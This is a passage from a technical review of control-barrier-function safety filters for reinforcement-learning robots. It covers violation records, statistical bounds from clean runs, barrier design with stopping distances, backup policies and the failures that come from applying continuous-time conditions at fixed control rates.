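In later tests with the filter on, the two agents failed to reach the goal in 10 and 12 of 1,000 random environments. A caption in the paper defines failure as a collision with an obstacle or wall. If that definition applies to the whole test, about 1 per cent of the runs ended in a collision despite the filter, possibly because it considers only the nearest obstacle. However, some of the failures may have been timeouts, which the training task penalizes separately.

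For the humanoid robot, Yang and colleagues report how the finished policy behaved, but not how often the simulated robot violated a barrier condition during training.

Cinun and Hu use a more realistic simulation, in which the agent steers a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, across a room full of obstacles. The agent sends velocity commands at 10 Hz to a separate walking controller, which runs at 50 Hz and does not change during training. The filter predicts how the robot would move if it braked now, and checks the predicted path at 20 moments over the next four seconds. A laser scanner supplies up to 120 obstacle points, so each decision involves up to 2,400 predicted clearances. The filter combines these with the current clearances into a single function and applies the continuous-time barrier condition to it.

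The paper reports the success rate during training, but not the number of violations. Over five seeds, the agent needed an average of 4.06 million recorded steps before its success rate first reached 90 per cent. Until then, more than one episode in ten was unsuccessful, although the filter was on throughout. Some of these episodes may have ended in timeouts. The others ended when the robot hit an obstacle, touched the outer wall or fell over, and the filter's model does not include falling. The success rate therefore doesn't measure how often the barrier condition itself failed.

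After training, Cinun and Hu tested the agents on the training maps with the filter on. Their agent failed in 0.3 per cent of episodes, while an agent whose filter checked only current clearances failed in 8.0 per cent. This supports their case for checking whether the robot can still stop. On three unfamiliar maps, with 500 episodes each, their agent failed in 1.2, 11.4 and 38.6 per cent of episodes. A real robot reached its goal in 22 of 30 attempts on one course and 23 of 30 on another.

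The earlier experiments recorded no such failures. A likely reason for the difference is that the filter's model is much simpler than the simulated robot. The model treats the robot as a flat shape that follows velocity commands after a short lag, whereas the simulator computes the motion of four legs in contact with the ground. In the two-dimensional task of Yang and colleagues, the simulator moves the agent with the same simple equation that the filter uses.

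The violations recorded also depend on how a violation is defined. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (2024), Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues trained an agent to fly around another spacecraft and inspect it. Their filter simultaneously enforces limits on distance, speed, rotation, temperature, battery charge and camera direction. The battery constraint requires a charge of at least 1 kilojoule, but the episode ends in failure only when the charge reaches zero. An agent that let the battery fall to half a kilojoule would therefore violate the constraint, but the episode could still count as a success.

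The same researchers also ran the filter at a higher rate than the agent, so that it could correct an action more than once before the agent made its next decision. They used continuous-time barriers. (A related 2024 paper led by David van Wijk, *Safe Spacecraft Inspection via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Discrete Control Barrier Functions*, uses discrete-time ones.)

### Timing and model settings

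The table lists the settings needed to interpret these records. "Not given" means the paper's description of the experiment does not include the value.

| Experiment | Control period | Physics step | What the filter knew | How the paper checked safety | Where training ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, pendulum | Not given (the Gym default is 0.05 s) | Same as control period | Equations with mass and length 40% too large, plus a Gaussian process | Largest angle in each episode | Simulation |
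| Cheng and colleagues, cars | Not given | Not given | Own car without drag, inaccurate model of other drivers, plus a Gaussian process | Smallest gap in each episode | Simulation |
| Emam and colleagues, wheeled robot | Not given | Same as control period | Exact equations except for the slope, which a Gaussian process learned | States at control steps | Simulation |
| Emam and colleagues, cars | Not given | Same as control period | Exact model of own car, plus a Gaussian process for the others | States at control steps | Simulation |
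| Zhao and colleagues, Safety Gym | Not given | Not given | The training simulator itself | Cost at each agent step | Simulation |
| Yang and colleagues, navigation | Not given | Same as control period | Exact equation of motion, except in runs with added noise | Collisions with obstacles and walls | Simulation |
| Yang and colleagues, humanoid | 0.02 s | 0.005 s | Simplified motion of the body or foot | No training violations reported | Simulation, then tests on a real robot |
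| Cinun and Hu, four-legged robot | 0.1 s | Not given (walking controller runs every 0.02 s) | Simplified motion of the body and obstacle points from the scanner | Collisions, falls and wall contact | Simulation, then tests on a real robot |

Only the last two rows give a control period. Anyone repeating the other experiments at a different control rate would first have to find the original rate in the published code.

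In four of the rows, the physics step equals the control period, so checking at each control step covers every simulated state. But the humanoid simulation runs four physics steps per control step.

### What a record of zero violations shows

Suppose that each episode has the same probability p of a violation and that the episodes are independent. The probability that n episodes all turn out safe is

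(1 − p)^n.

If p is large, a clean record is unlikely. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of a clean record falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If no violations occur in *n* episodes, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. The 3 is rounded from 2.996, the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05. After 30 clean episodes, the violation rate could still be almost 10 per cent, and after 300 it could be 1 per cent. Showing that it is below one in a million would take 3 million clean episodes.

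The same rule applies to operating time. A 200-step episode of the pendulum task lasts 10 seconds at the default control period, so 300 episodes without a violation amount to 50 minutes. That record is compatible with one violation every 17 minutes, which may be acceptable for a toy pendulum but not for a machine that runs all day near people.

Counting control steps instead of episodes would make the bound misleadingly tight, because consecutive steps are not independent. A pendulum that is safely upright at one step is almost certain to be safe at the next, so the second observation adds very little information. With 200 steps per episode, 300 episodes contain 60,000 steps, and the bound would be 3/60,000, or 0.005 per cent.

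Episodes from the same training run are not independent either, because they share a random seed, a sequence of policies and, in some experiments, a Gaussian process fitted to the same data. If a seed leads to a poor fit, the risk of violations may rise in many episodes at once. Counting runs rather than episodes is therefore a better way to estimate whether the next training run will be free of violations.

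This makes the evidence look much weaker. With ten clean runs, the upper bound on the probability that a new run contains a violation is 26 per cent, and with five it is 45 per cent. These figures come from the exact formula, because the approximation 3/n is too rough for such small numbers. Emam and colleagues had 40 clean runs per task across their four filtered variants, and pooling them lowers the bound to 7 per cent. Zhao and colleagues also had 40 in the main experiment, but these were spread over eight versions of the task, with five runs for each.

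The actual risk may be far lower than these bounds. If a proof or a good model gives independent reason to trust the filter, a few runs without violations can confirm that the software works as intended. Without such a reason, a few clean runs are still consistent with a substantial risk of failure. The bounds also cover only violations that the experimenters would have recorded in the simulated task.

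### Why a changing policy complicates the calculation

The rule of three assumes that every episode has the same probability of a violation. This doesn't hold during training, which is meant to change the policy. The Gaussian process may also change, which would change the filter.

If episode i has its own probability pᵢ of a violation, the probability of recording no violations is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ. This product is never larger than it would be if every episode had the average probability. The 3/n bound therefore still holds, but for the *average* risk over the episodes that took place. It holds even when each policy depends on earlier episodes, as long as pᵢ is the risk of episode i given all of them.

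The average risk over a run can be low even if the early episodes, for which the designer wanted a filter, are dangerous. Suppose that each of the first ten episodes in a 1,000-episode run has a 20 per cent risk of a violation and the rest have none. The average risk is 0.2 per cent, below the bound of 0.3 per cent. The run has an 11 per cent chance of finishing without a violation, so a record of no violations would not rule out this pattern at the usual 95 per cent level.

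The average is also weak evidence about the finished policy. If the policy stopped changing much only in the last 50 episodes, only those 50 count as evidence about it, and the bound is 6 per cent. A simple remedy is to stop training and run many test episodes with the policy fixed. Another is to run simulations in parallel. If 4,096 copies each complete an episode before the next policy update, all the episodes test the same policy, and if none has a violation, the bound is about 0.07 per cent.

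Late episodes can also be poor evidence about the filter. By the end of the pendulum experiment, the policy was safe without corrections, so the filter could have been faulty without causing a violation. If a filter intervenes only in the first 60 of 1,000 violation-free episodes, only those 60 test it, and the upper bound on its failure rate in episodes where it intervenes is 5 per cent, not 0.3 per cent. The DDPG car's filter was tested for longer because the car's badly trained policy kept needing corrections.

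Researchers could make this visible with little effort by logging the number of filter interventions, the largest slack and the lowest value of h for each episode, along with any violations. Cheng and colleagues came closest by plotting the largest angle and the smallest gap for every episode, which shows both whether the system crossed the limit and how near it came.

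## Is there always a safe action left at a given control rate?

Whether the filter has a safe action to choose depends on how strong the actuators are and on what h measures. If h depends on position alone, a fast machine can count as safe when it is already too close to an obstacle to stop. A higher control rate doesn't solve this. The usual remedies are to include speed in h, or to check at every step that a known emergency manoeuvre would still work.

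### A barrier on distance alone

Suppose a vehicle is 0.1 metres from a wall and driving straight at it at 2 metres a second. Its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second squared, and the control period is 0.1 seconds. If h is the distance to the wall, then h = 0.1 and the vehicle counts as safe. Even with full braking, however, the next distance is

0.1 − 2 × 0.1 + 5 × 0.1²/2 = −0.075 metres.

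No permitted action satisfies the discrete-time barrier condition for any value of η. A filter with slack would brake fully, and the vehicle would still hit the wall at 1.7 metres a second. Stopping from speed v with braking b takes a distance of v²/(2b), which is 0.4 metres here, so the collision became unavoidable 0.3 metres earlier.

With a control period of 0.02 seconds, full braking leaves the vehicle 0.061 metres from the wall after one step and 0.024 metres after two. A filter with η = 1 accepts both steps but has no permitted action at the third, so the faster controller only postpones the failure by two steps.

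A smaller η makes the filter intervene earlier, but it doesn't guarantee a solution either. With η = 0.05 and the same short period, a vehicle approaching from 0.8 metres must be at least 0.76 metres away at the next step, which it achieves without braking. At the following step it must be at least 0.722 metres away, but without braking it would be at 0.72. It would have to brake at 10 metres per second squared, twice its limit, to gain the missing 2 millimetres within 0.02 seconds. The condition therefore has no solution, even though the vehicle has almost twice the distance it needs to stop.

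### Adding speed to the barrier

A better barrier subtracts the stopping distance:

h(d, v) = d − v²/(2b),

where d is the distance to the wall and v is the approach speed. (If the vehicle is moving away, h is simply d.) The vehicle in the first example now has h = 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so it is outside the safe set, and the filter's task is to keep it from getting there.

The hardest case is a vehicle on the boundary, with d = 0.4 and v = 2. After 0.1 seconds of full braking, it is 0.225 metres from the wall and moving at 1.5 metres a second. Its stopping distance is then 1.5²/10 = 0.225 metres, so h is still zero. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h never falls. For this barrier, full braking therefore meets the condition for every η and every control period, and a safe action exists at any control rate.

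The filter doesn't always have to brake fully. When the vehicle is at 0.45 metres and moving at 2 metres per second, h is 0.05. With Δt = 0.1 and η = 1, it must brake at 3.6 metres per second squared or more. With η = 0.1, it must brake at 4.9 or more.

The guarantee depends on the braking limit b. If a wet road reduces b from 5 to 4, the vehicle needs 0.5 metres to stop, and it can no longer stop in time from the state that the filter treats as the edge of the safe set. A designer therefore has to use the weakest braking the vehicle might have. Delays also increase the distance needed to stop. At 10 Hz, if each command takes effect one control period late, the vehicle travels another 0.2 metres before braking, which is half the stopping distance at the original limit of 5.

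The stopping distance also makes h nonlinear, so the quadratic program for affine barriers no longer applies directly. This matters little for a vehicle on a straight line, because the permitted accelerations still form a single interval.

### How a discrete model can hide the problem

Control theorists describe the weakness of the distance barrier by its *relative degree*, the number of times h must be differentiated before the action appears. The first derivative of distance is minus the approach speed, which the brakes cannot change instantly. The second derivative contains the acceleration, so the relative degree is two. The barrier that subtracts the stopping distance has relative degree one while the vehicle is approaching, because its first derivative contains the acceleration.

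In discrete time, the corresponding number is how many steps pass before the action affects h. This depends on the formula the model uses for a step, and three common formulas give different answers for the same vehicle:

- The explicit Euler method moves the vehicle at its old speed for the whole step. Braking has no effect on the next distance, so the action appears only after two steps.
- An exact calculation with a constant braking force b adds bΔt²/2 to the next distance. The action appears after one step.
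- The semi-implicit Euler method updates the speed first and then moves the vehicle at the new speed. The action again appears after one step, but braking adds bΔt², twice the exact amount.

With explicit Euler, the action has no effect on the next distance, so a designer using a distance barrier notices the problem at once. The problem is harder to notice with the other two formulas because the action has some effect and the solver runs normally, even though the effect may be far too small. In the exact model, full braking adds 2.5 centimetres to the next distance when Δt is 0.1 seconds but only 1 millimetre when it is 0.02 seconds. Shortening the period by a factor of five reduces the distance travelled per step by the same factor but reduces the effect of braking by a factor of 25.

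The pendulum of Cheng and colleagues uses the semi-implicit formula, so a torque u adds 3uΔt²/(ml²) to the angle in one step, where m is the mass and l the length. On a real pendulum, a torque held constant over the step would change the angle by half that amount to leading order. The table shows the effect of the maximum torque, 15, for m = l = 1 and Δt = 0.05 seconds, and the result of the earlier braking test, in which the vehicle starts with h = 0 and brakes fully for 0.1 seconds.

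| Model of one step | Change in the pendulum's angle due to torque | Vehicle's predicted h after braking |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 0 | −0.025 m |
| Exact hold | About 0.056 rad | 0 |
| Semi-implicit Euler | 0.1125 rad | +0.025 m |

For the vehicle, a filter with the explicit Euler model finds no permitted action, although full braking would be safe. The semi-implicit model overestimates the available room, so with η = 1 the filter accepts braking at only 4.4 metres per second squared. After that step, the real vehicle is 0.222 metres from the wall and needs 0.244 metres to stop, so a collision is unavoidable.

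In the pendulum experiment, the simulator and the filter's nominal model use the same formula, so this error does not occur. On a real pendulum, the extra angle would add to the torque-dependent residual that the filter's Gaussian process cannot represent.

### What published pendulum code shows

Cheng and colleagues limit only the pendulum's angle, to 1 radian either side of upright. Their method also allows barriers that include the angular velocity, but the paper doesn't list the coefficients they used. OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, contains an independent reimplementation that sets Δt to 0.05 seconds and gives torque the same effect on the angle.

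This reimplementation is a poor guide to how the original filter performs. It measures residuals against a pendulum with mass and length 2, but adds them to predictions for a pendulum with mass and length 1. Its on-policy version also adds exploration noise after the filter has corrected the average action. If the corrected average lies exactly on the limit, about half of the executed actions break the barrier condition.

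The library has another pendulum filter, written for a different learning algorithm. Its barriers depend only on the angle, and it uses η = 0.99, so the pendulum may use almost all of its remaining margin in one step. The code calculates the lowest and highest torques that satisfy the barriers, then clips both to the motor's limits of −15 and 15.

At an angle of 0.9 radians and an outward velocity of 4 radians a second, the barrier requires a torque of −17.3 or lower. The function returns a lower bound of −15 and an upper bound of −17.3, so no torque satisfies both. The function does not check for this.

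A slightly slower pendulum passes the test but crosses the limit one step later. At 0.9 radians and 3.6 radians a second, the code's equations predict that a torque of −15 will bring the pendulum to 0.996 radians, just inside the limit. But it is still moving outwards at 1.9 radians a second, and another step at full torque takes it to 1.011 radians. At 0.9 radians, full torque slows the pendulum by about 33 radians per second squared, so stopping from 3.6 radians a second takes about 0.2 radians, twice the available margin. With the torque held constant, a real pendulum would already be past the limit by the end of the first step, at about 1.04 radians.

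The pendulum is moving fast in these states, and it may never reach them if it starts near upright with a sensible policy. The motor is also strong for the task, since holding the pendulum still at 1 radian takes a torque of 4.2, less than a third of the maximum. If the maximum torque were 4, no barrier could make the whole region from −1 to 1 radian safe, because near the edge the pendulum would fall outwards even from rest.

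### A design rule for mobile robots

Zhao and colleagues offer a general rule for choosing a barrier that always leaves a safe action. It covers robots that move in a plane and have to avoid round obstacles. With the sign changed so that h ≥ 0 means safe, their barrier for discrete-time systems is

h = d − d_min − σ + k × (rate of change of d).

Here d is the distance between the centres of the robot and the obstacle, and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. The constant k, in seconds, determines how much extra distance the robot must keep when it approaches faster, and σ is a fixed margin.

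To see how large k must be, consider a robot that drives straight at the obstacle at speed v and brakes at b. In one step its distance term falls by vΔt − bΔt²/2, while the speed term rises by kbΔt. So h does not fall if

k ≥ v/b − Δt/2.

Zhao and colleagues use a slightly stricter requirement that covers every direction of travel:

(v_max + δ₀/Δt) / k ≤ the smaller of the braking and acceleration limits.

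The constant δ₀ sets how fast the robot must recover if it starts in an unsafe state. With δ₀ = 0 and equal limits on braking and acceleration, the rule becomes k ≥ v_max/b, so k must be at least the time the robot needs to stop from its top speed. The rule no longer depends on the control period and is the same as the paper's continuous-time rule.

σ still depends on the control period, because it must exceed the most clearance the robot can lose in one step. Without this margin, the robot could cross the boundary of the original safe set between two measurements. For the vehicle with a top speed of 2 metres per second and braking of 5 metres per second squared, k must be at least 0.4 seconds, and at 10 Hz σ must be more than 0.2 metres. At top speed, the vehicle therefore has to stay about 1 metre from the wall, although it can stop in 0.4 metres. At 50 Hz the required distance falls to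 about 0.84 metres. Most of the excess comes from using a linear function of v to approximate a stopping distance that grows with v².

In their Safety Gym experiments, Zhao and colleagues used k = 0.375 for small obstacles and k = 0.5 for large ones, with no forced recovery. By the rule above, these values are large enough if the robot can stop from top speed within 0.375 and 0.5 seconds, respectively.

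Zhao and colleagues also mapped which actions were safe, meaning that they raised h, in one randomly chosen unsafe state. When h was the distance alone, as in Safety Gym's own cost, every combination of driving and turning lowered h. With a speed term weighted by k, some actions were safe, and their number grew with k. But the agent's reward fell as k rose, because the robot had to keep further from obstacles. They therefore recommend the smallest k that leaves a safe action in every state.

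The proof makes two further assumptions that a designer would have to check. One is that the robot can produce any combination of acceleration and turning within its limits. A car cannot do this at the limit of its grip, because its tyres share the available force between braking and steering. The other is that no more than one obstacle is critical at a time. An obstacle is critical if h could reach zero within one step. For the vehicle above, h can fall by almost 0.4 metres per step at 10 Hz but only 0.08 metres at 50 Hz, so obstacles have to be further apart at the lower rate.

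### What the sampling-time condition is for

Zhao and colleagues also require the control period to satisfy

v_max/(4Δt) − b/2 > (a_m + v_max w_m)(b/v_max + w_m) Δt.

Here a_m is the larger of the braking and acceleration limits, and w_m is the highest rate at which the angle between the robot's heading and the obstacle can change. If the limits on speed, acceleration and turning are all 1, the condition becomes

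1/(4Δt) − 1/2 > 4Δt, or 16Δt² + 2Δt − 1 < 0.

This holds for Δt below about 0.195 seconds. At 0.1 seconds, the left side of the first inequality is 2 and the right side is 0.4. At 0.2 seconds, they are 0.75 and 0.8.

The limit is shorter for faster machines. For the vehicle in the braking example, it is about 0.101 seconds if w_m is 1 radian a second, so a 10 Hz controller barely meets it. But w_m also includes the rate at which the angle to an obstacle changes as the vehicle moves past. At 2 metres a second and a distance of half a metre, that rate alone can reach 4 radians a second, which lowers the limit to about 0.064 seconds.

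Zhao and colleagues need this timing inequality for a robot that is already in an unsafe state and has to get out. Their proof that a safe action exists doesn't use it, but relies on the rule for k and considers only braking or accelerating at a constant angle to the obstacle.

The required rise in h at each step is δ₀|cos α|, where α is the angle between the robot's heading and the direction of the obstacle. If the robot moves sideways past the obstacle, cos α is zero and h doesn't have to rise, so the robot could circle the obstacle forever. An additional routine detects this case and makes the robot accelerate or brake if it is moving slower than half its top speed, and turn otherwise. The timing condition ensures that a safe turn exists. With a longer control period, the terms that the proof neglects for small steps could outweigh the benefit of turning.

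In 20 trials from the same unsafe state, the robot using this routine reached the safe set within 100 steps every time. The cost of an ordinary PPO agent went up and down without settling.

### Keeping an escape plan

The barriers above rely on a formula for the stopping distance or a rule for a particular kind of robot, but many machines have neither. For these, the filter can instead simulate a *backup policy*, a fixed emergency controller such as full braking. Each backup policy comes with a *backup set*, a small set of states in which it can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

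At each control step, the filter predicts the path the machine would take if it followed the backup policy for a time T. The current state is recoverable if that path stays safe and ends in the backup set. The barrier is either the lowest value of the original h along the path or the value of the backup set's own function at the end, whichever is smaller. A machine in a recoverable state always has a permitted action, because it can follow the backup policy. Actuator limits need no separate treatment, since the backup policy already respects them.

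For the vehicle, suppose the backup policy is full braking and the backup set is all states in which the vehicle is at rest and hasn't hit the wall. If T is at least 0.4 seconds, the time needed to stop from 2 metres a second, the smallest distance to the wall along the predicted path is d − v²/(2b), the barrier from the braking example. Simulating the path therefore accounts for the stopping distance without needing a formula for it. Oh and colleagues' fallback policy and Cinun and Hu's test of whether their robot can still stop rely on the same idea.

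The drawback is that a crude emergency controller makes many states look unrecoverable. If the only backup is to brake in a straight line, the filter will forbid speeds at which the vehicle could easily steer around the obstacle. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Rabiee and Safari (2023) let the agent learn an additional backup policy to enlarge the set of recoverable states. In the final version, presented at a 2025 conference, they call the algorithm RLBUS (reinforcement learning backup shield).

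RLBUS starts with one or more engineer-designed backup policies and adds a neural network as another. The barrier is approximately the largest of the values the policies achieve, so a state counts as recoverable if any one of them works. At the start of training, the network is usually useless and its predicted paths fail the test, so the filter relies on the designed policies. A bad network therefore reduces performance but not safety. Near a backup set, the neural policy gradually shifts from the network's output to the designed policy for that set.

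Two networks learn at the same time. One performs the task, and its proposed actions go through the filter. The other learns to escape, with the barrier value of each predicted path as its reward. It trains on paths that the filter has to simulate anyway. Because the task network determines where the machine operates, the escape network trains mostly where a larger recoverable set would be useful.

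The guarantee has several conditions. The engineer must know the equations of motion, and each designed policy must keep the machine in its backup set forever. If there are several backup sets, they must not overlap, even after a slight enlargement. The filter checks each predicted path only at intervals of T_s, so it also needs a margin of

ε_s = T_s × L × M / 2,

where L is the steepest slope of the original h and M is the highest speed at which the state can change under a backup policy. For the vehicle, L is 1 and M is √(2² + 5²), or about 5.4, since the state includes both distance and speed. With T_s = 0.02 seconds, the margin is about 5 centimetres.

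That margin covers gaps in the predicted path but not the time the machine holds each action. RLBUS uses the continuous-time barrier condition. Rabiee and Safari argue that safety carries over to a fixed control rate if the period is short enough and the margin is chosen appropriately, but they do not calculate how short the period has to be. The same question applies to the backup policies, because the proof treats them as reacting continuously. A controller that can balance a pendulum when it reacts continuously may fail if it reacts only ten times a second.

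The test of RLBUS used a simulated pendulum with a maximum torque of 1.5, enough to hold it still at any angle because gravity's effect never exceeds 1 in the same units. The safe set allowed angles up to about 2.6 radians from upright and angular velocities up to about 2 radians a second. Two designed policies balanced the pendulum near 0 and near π/2 radians. The task was to hold it at 0.8 radians, which was outside the region that either policy could recover from.

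The comparison used soft actor-critic, an off-policy learning algorithm, in three versions. Without a filter, the agent violated the limits several times during training. With a filter based on the two designed policies, it had no violations but could not reach the target. With RLBUS, it also had no violations, and a higher return. After 100 episodes, the recoverable set had grown to include the target.

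This is good evidence that a learned backup can make a filter less restrictive, but weaker evidence about safety on a real machine, because the filter had the exact equations of a system with only two state variables. If the real motor were weaker than the modelled one, the predicted escape could fail.

Machines with more state variables also need more computation per control step, because the filter must simulate every backup policy and compute how the result depends on the current state. For n state variables, the standard method solves n + n² equations. RLBUS uses a method that solves only 2n, so a drone with 12 state variables needs 24 equations instead of 156. The filter must still finish these simulations before the next action is due, so a longer prediction time T, which can make more states recoverable, may require a lower control rate.

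## What goes wrong when a continuous-time condition is applied at a fixed rate?

The continuous-time barrier condition limits how fast h may fall at each instant. A filter in a training loop checks the condition only once per control step, and the machine then holds the action for the whole control period Δt. The state changes meanwhile, so an action that met the condition at the start of the period may violate it before the end. The violation is often tiny and shrinks as Δt does, but in some cases a faster control rate does not remove it.

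### Why training loops use it anyway

For control-affine dynamics, ds/dt = f(s) + g(s)a, the condition is

∇h(s)ᵀf(s) + ∇h(s)ᵀg(s) a ≥ −α h(s).

The continuous-time condition is linear in a even when h is curved, whereas the discrete-time condition usually is not. Yang and colleagues chose the continuous-time condition for this reason. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...* (Brunke, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) attributes the continuous-time condition's continued popularity on real machines to the same difference, and adds that it has often worked well there, especially with short control periods.

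The advantage is greatest when h is a neural network. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2023) trained a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each as h for a simulated point robot. They used it in a quadratic-program filter while the PPO algorithm trained the robot to reach a goal. Several paths hit an obstacle with the filter off, and none did with it on. But Wang and colleagues state that the guarantee needs an infinite control frequency, and they call the gap between continuous controllers and their discrete implementations an open question. Their verification method checks that every state has an action that meets the continuous condition, but not what happens while the robot holds that action.

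A simple case shows the problem. Suppose a point robot moves at exactly the velocity v it receives, inside a circular arena with a radius of 1 metre. Let q be its position measured from the centre and h(q) = 1 − ‖q‖². The robot is on the edge, where h = 0, and the policy proposes a velocity along the edge. This velocity is at right angles to the gradient, so dh/dt is zero and the filter passes the proposal. But the robot moves in a straight line, and the edge curves away from it. After one control period,

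h = −‖v‖² Δt².

At a speed of 1 metre per second and a control period of 20 milliseconds, the robot ends up 0.2 millimetres outside the arena. A shorter period reduces this distance but cannot eliminate it. The discrete-time condition would have rejected the proposed action.

### The argument from fast filtering

Emam and colleagues compute each new state in their simulations with the Euler method. They write that this approximation "has no effect on safety" because the filter ensures safety in continuous time. For safety between filter updates, they rely on a theorem in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016). They take it to mean that, under certain continuity assumptions, the system stays safe if the filter runs often enough.

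In the 2016 preprint, the theorem with the number they cite proves that the filter's output is *locally Lipschitz* inside the safe set. This means that around each state, a small change in the state changes the executed action by at most a fixed multiple of that change. Ames and colleagues need this property to show that the equations of motion have a unique solution when the filter acts continuously. The theorem contains no sampling rate and does not cover held actions.

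It is hard to derive a sampling rate from this result. The theorem covers *reciprocal* barriers, such as 1/h, which grow without limit towards the edge of the safe set. The fixed multiple can also grow without limit there, so there may be no single rate that is fast enough for every state. Ames and colleagues also say that the Lipschitz property is not guaranteed once the program includes actuator limits, which the filter for almost any real machine must include.

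A direct calculation gives a better idea of what fast filtering achieves. Suppose that, while the machine holds an action, the quantity dh/dt + αh changes by at most L per second. It is at least zero when the filter checks it, so it stays above −LΔt until the next check. It follows that

h(t) ≥ e^(−αt) h(0) − LΔt/α.

Running the filter more often shrinks the last term in proportion to Δt, but keeping h at or above zero also requires a safety margin at least as large as that term. For a well-behaved barrier, the claim by Emam and colleagues that the filter is safe if it runs fast enough is therefore nearly right, but without that margin a fast enough filter is only almost safe.

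They recorded no violations, but their wheeled-robot task was a poor test of the timing argument. The barrier there is the squared distance to a round obstacle minus a constant. If d is the step the robot takes, the exact change is

h(q + d) = h(q) + ∇h(q)ᵀd + ‖d‖².

The last term is positive, so the error from the Euler step adds to the safety margin. With a linear term αh, the continuous condition therefore implies the discrete one with η = αΔt for any period Δt that satisfies αΔt ≤ 1. The simulated robot would also have stayed outside its obstacles at 5 Hz, as long as the filter's estimate of the disturbance was right.

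The error has the opposite sign in the quadcopter task, where the drone must also stay within a set distance of a safety operator. The barrier for this constraint is a constant minus a squared distance, as in the circular arena, so each Euler step leaves h slightly below the predicted value.

When the control period is too long, Emam and colleagues suggest holding the policy's proposed action and solving the filter's program several times before the next decision, each time with a new measurement. They leave this to future work and give no formula for the necessary rate. Ames and colleagues report rates of 200 Hz to 1 kHz for related quadratic-program controllers on a walking robot and scale-model cars, which is 4 to 20 times the rate of a 50 Hz policy.

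### A filter that fails at 1,000 Hz

The theorem's remaining assumption is that the action affects the barrier h at every state inside the safe set. No smooth barrier on a bounded safe set can meet this assumption, because h has a highest point inside the set and its gradient is zero there. This is usually harmless, because h is large near that point and the condition would accept any moderate action there anyway. It is dangerous when the action's effect on dh/dt vanishes close to the edge of the safe set.

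Brunke and colleagues built such a case from a model fitted to flight data from a real quadrotor. If x is the position and v the velocity, the model and the barrier are

dv/dt = −0.09x + 0.10v + 18.09a

h = 1 − 1.31x² − 4v².

Differentiating h gives

dh/dt = −2.62xv − 8v (dv/dt).

The action appears only in the last term, which has v as a factor, so that term vanishes whenever the drone is at rest. The filter then accepts any action.

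In the simulation, the policy always proposed a = −0.1, and the filter ran every millisecond with α = 1. The filtered drone still left the safe set. The executed action also began to *chatter*, or switch rapidly between very different values, which ranged from −3.20 to 2.04.

Both failures follow from the equations. Suppose the drone is at rest on the edge, at x = −0.874. The condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, so the filter passes the proposed action, which accelerates the drone outwards at 1.73. A millisecond later, h is about −0.00001. The violation is negligible, but the filter now has to make h rise, and it has very little influence over h because the drone is hardly moving.

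Suppose the violation has grown to h = −0.001 and the drone is drifting outwards at 0.00001. The condition then requires an inward acceleration of at least 12.8. If the drone is drifting inwards at the same speed, the condition requires an outward acceleration of at least 12.2, because h also decreases as speed increases. Holding either acceleration for one millisecond changes the velocity by more than a thousand times the original drift. The drone overshoots zero velocity, and the same problem recurs when the drone next comes close to rest.

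The discrete-time condition does not have this blind spot. For the drone at rest on the edge, an acceleration A held for one period gives

h(next) ≈ (1.14A − 4A²) Δt².

This is at least zero only if A lies between 0 and about 0.29. A discrete filter with an accurate model would therefore reject the proposed action and choose A = 0, which keeps the drone where it is. The action affects h at the end of the period but not the slope of h at the starting instant.

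Brunke and colleagues repeated the test on a Crazyflie, a miniature quadrotor, with a control period of 0.167 seconds. The drone started at a height of 1.25 metres, and the policy's proposed thrust was 5 per cent less than the drone needed to hover. The filter was supposed to stop the drone before it reached the floor. Near zero velocity, the executed thrust jumped between 14 per cent below and 37 per cent above the drone's weight, and the drone left the safe set. Even without chattering, the proposed thrust would let a drone at rest on the lower edge of the safe set drop about 7 millimetres and reach 0.08 metres a second before the next decision.

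Neither test involved a learning agent, since the policy proposed a constant action from one starting state. The tests show that a rate of 1,000 Hz does not by itself guarantee safety, but they do not show how often training would lead to such states. An exploring agent could easily reach them, because a drone has to pass through zero velocity to reverse direction.

### Three ways to repair the filter

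Brunke and colleagues tried three repairs that keep the program easy to solve. One is a penalty in the filter's objective that pulls the executed action towards that of a known safe backup controller. With â as the proposed action, the filter minimizes

½‖a − â‖² + r/(2‖c‖²) · ‖a − a_backup‖², where c = ∇h(s)ᵀg(s).

The vector c measures how strongly the action affects dh/dt. As c approaches zero, the penalty dominates, and below a tiny threshold the filter applies the backup action, which for the quadrotor was hovering thrust. The simulated drone no longer chattered or left the safe set. The real drone also stayed in the safe set. It still chattered, but its thrust varied by no more than about 2 per cent of its weight while it did. The method adds almost no computation, but it requires a backup controller that is safe where c is near zero. If that controller never moves the machine to a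 state where the action affects dh/dt again, the filter will keep using it forever.

A designer can also move the safe set. Brunke and colleagues rotated the ellipse by 30 degrees so that the states where the control input has no influence over h lay where the policy's own action was safe. Chattering and violations disappeared in simulation and on the real drone. A rotated barrier may not be valid, so the designer has to check it again. The designer also has to know how the policy behaves in those states, which is a problem during training because the policy keeps changing.

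The last repair replaces the ellipse with a smaller, flat-sided set, chosen so that the action affects every side. The set had seven sides in simulation and five on the real drone. The real drone briefly left the smaller set but stayed inside the ellipse, and Brunke and colleagues suggest that an inaccurate model or the long control period may have caused this. They also note that the smaller set excludes a large part of the ellipse.

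With flat sides and a linear model, though, there is little reason to use the continuous-time condition, because the filter could check the next state directly by solving the same kind of quadratic program that Cheng and colleagues used.

### The same robot under both conditions

Zhao and colleagues compared the two conditions on a simulated robot that drives forwards and turns, with a control period of 0.01 seconds. Their barrier is h = e² − R², where e is the distance from the obstacle's centre to the line through the robot along its heading, and R is the sum of the two radii. A negative h means that the line of travel passes too close to the obstacle. The robot started with h negative and a simple controller that drove it forwards at constant speed, and the filter had to turn it away.

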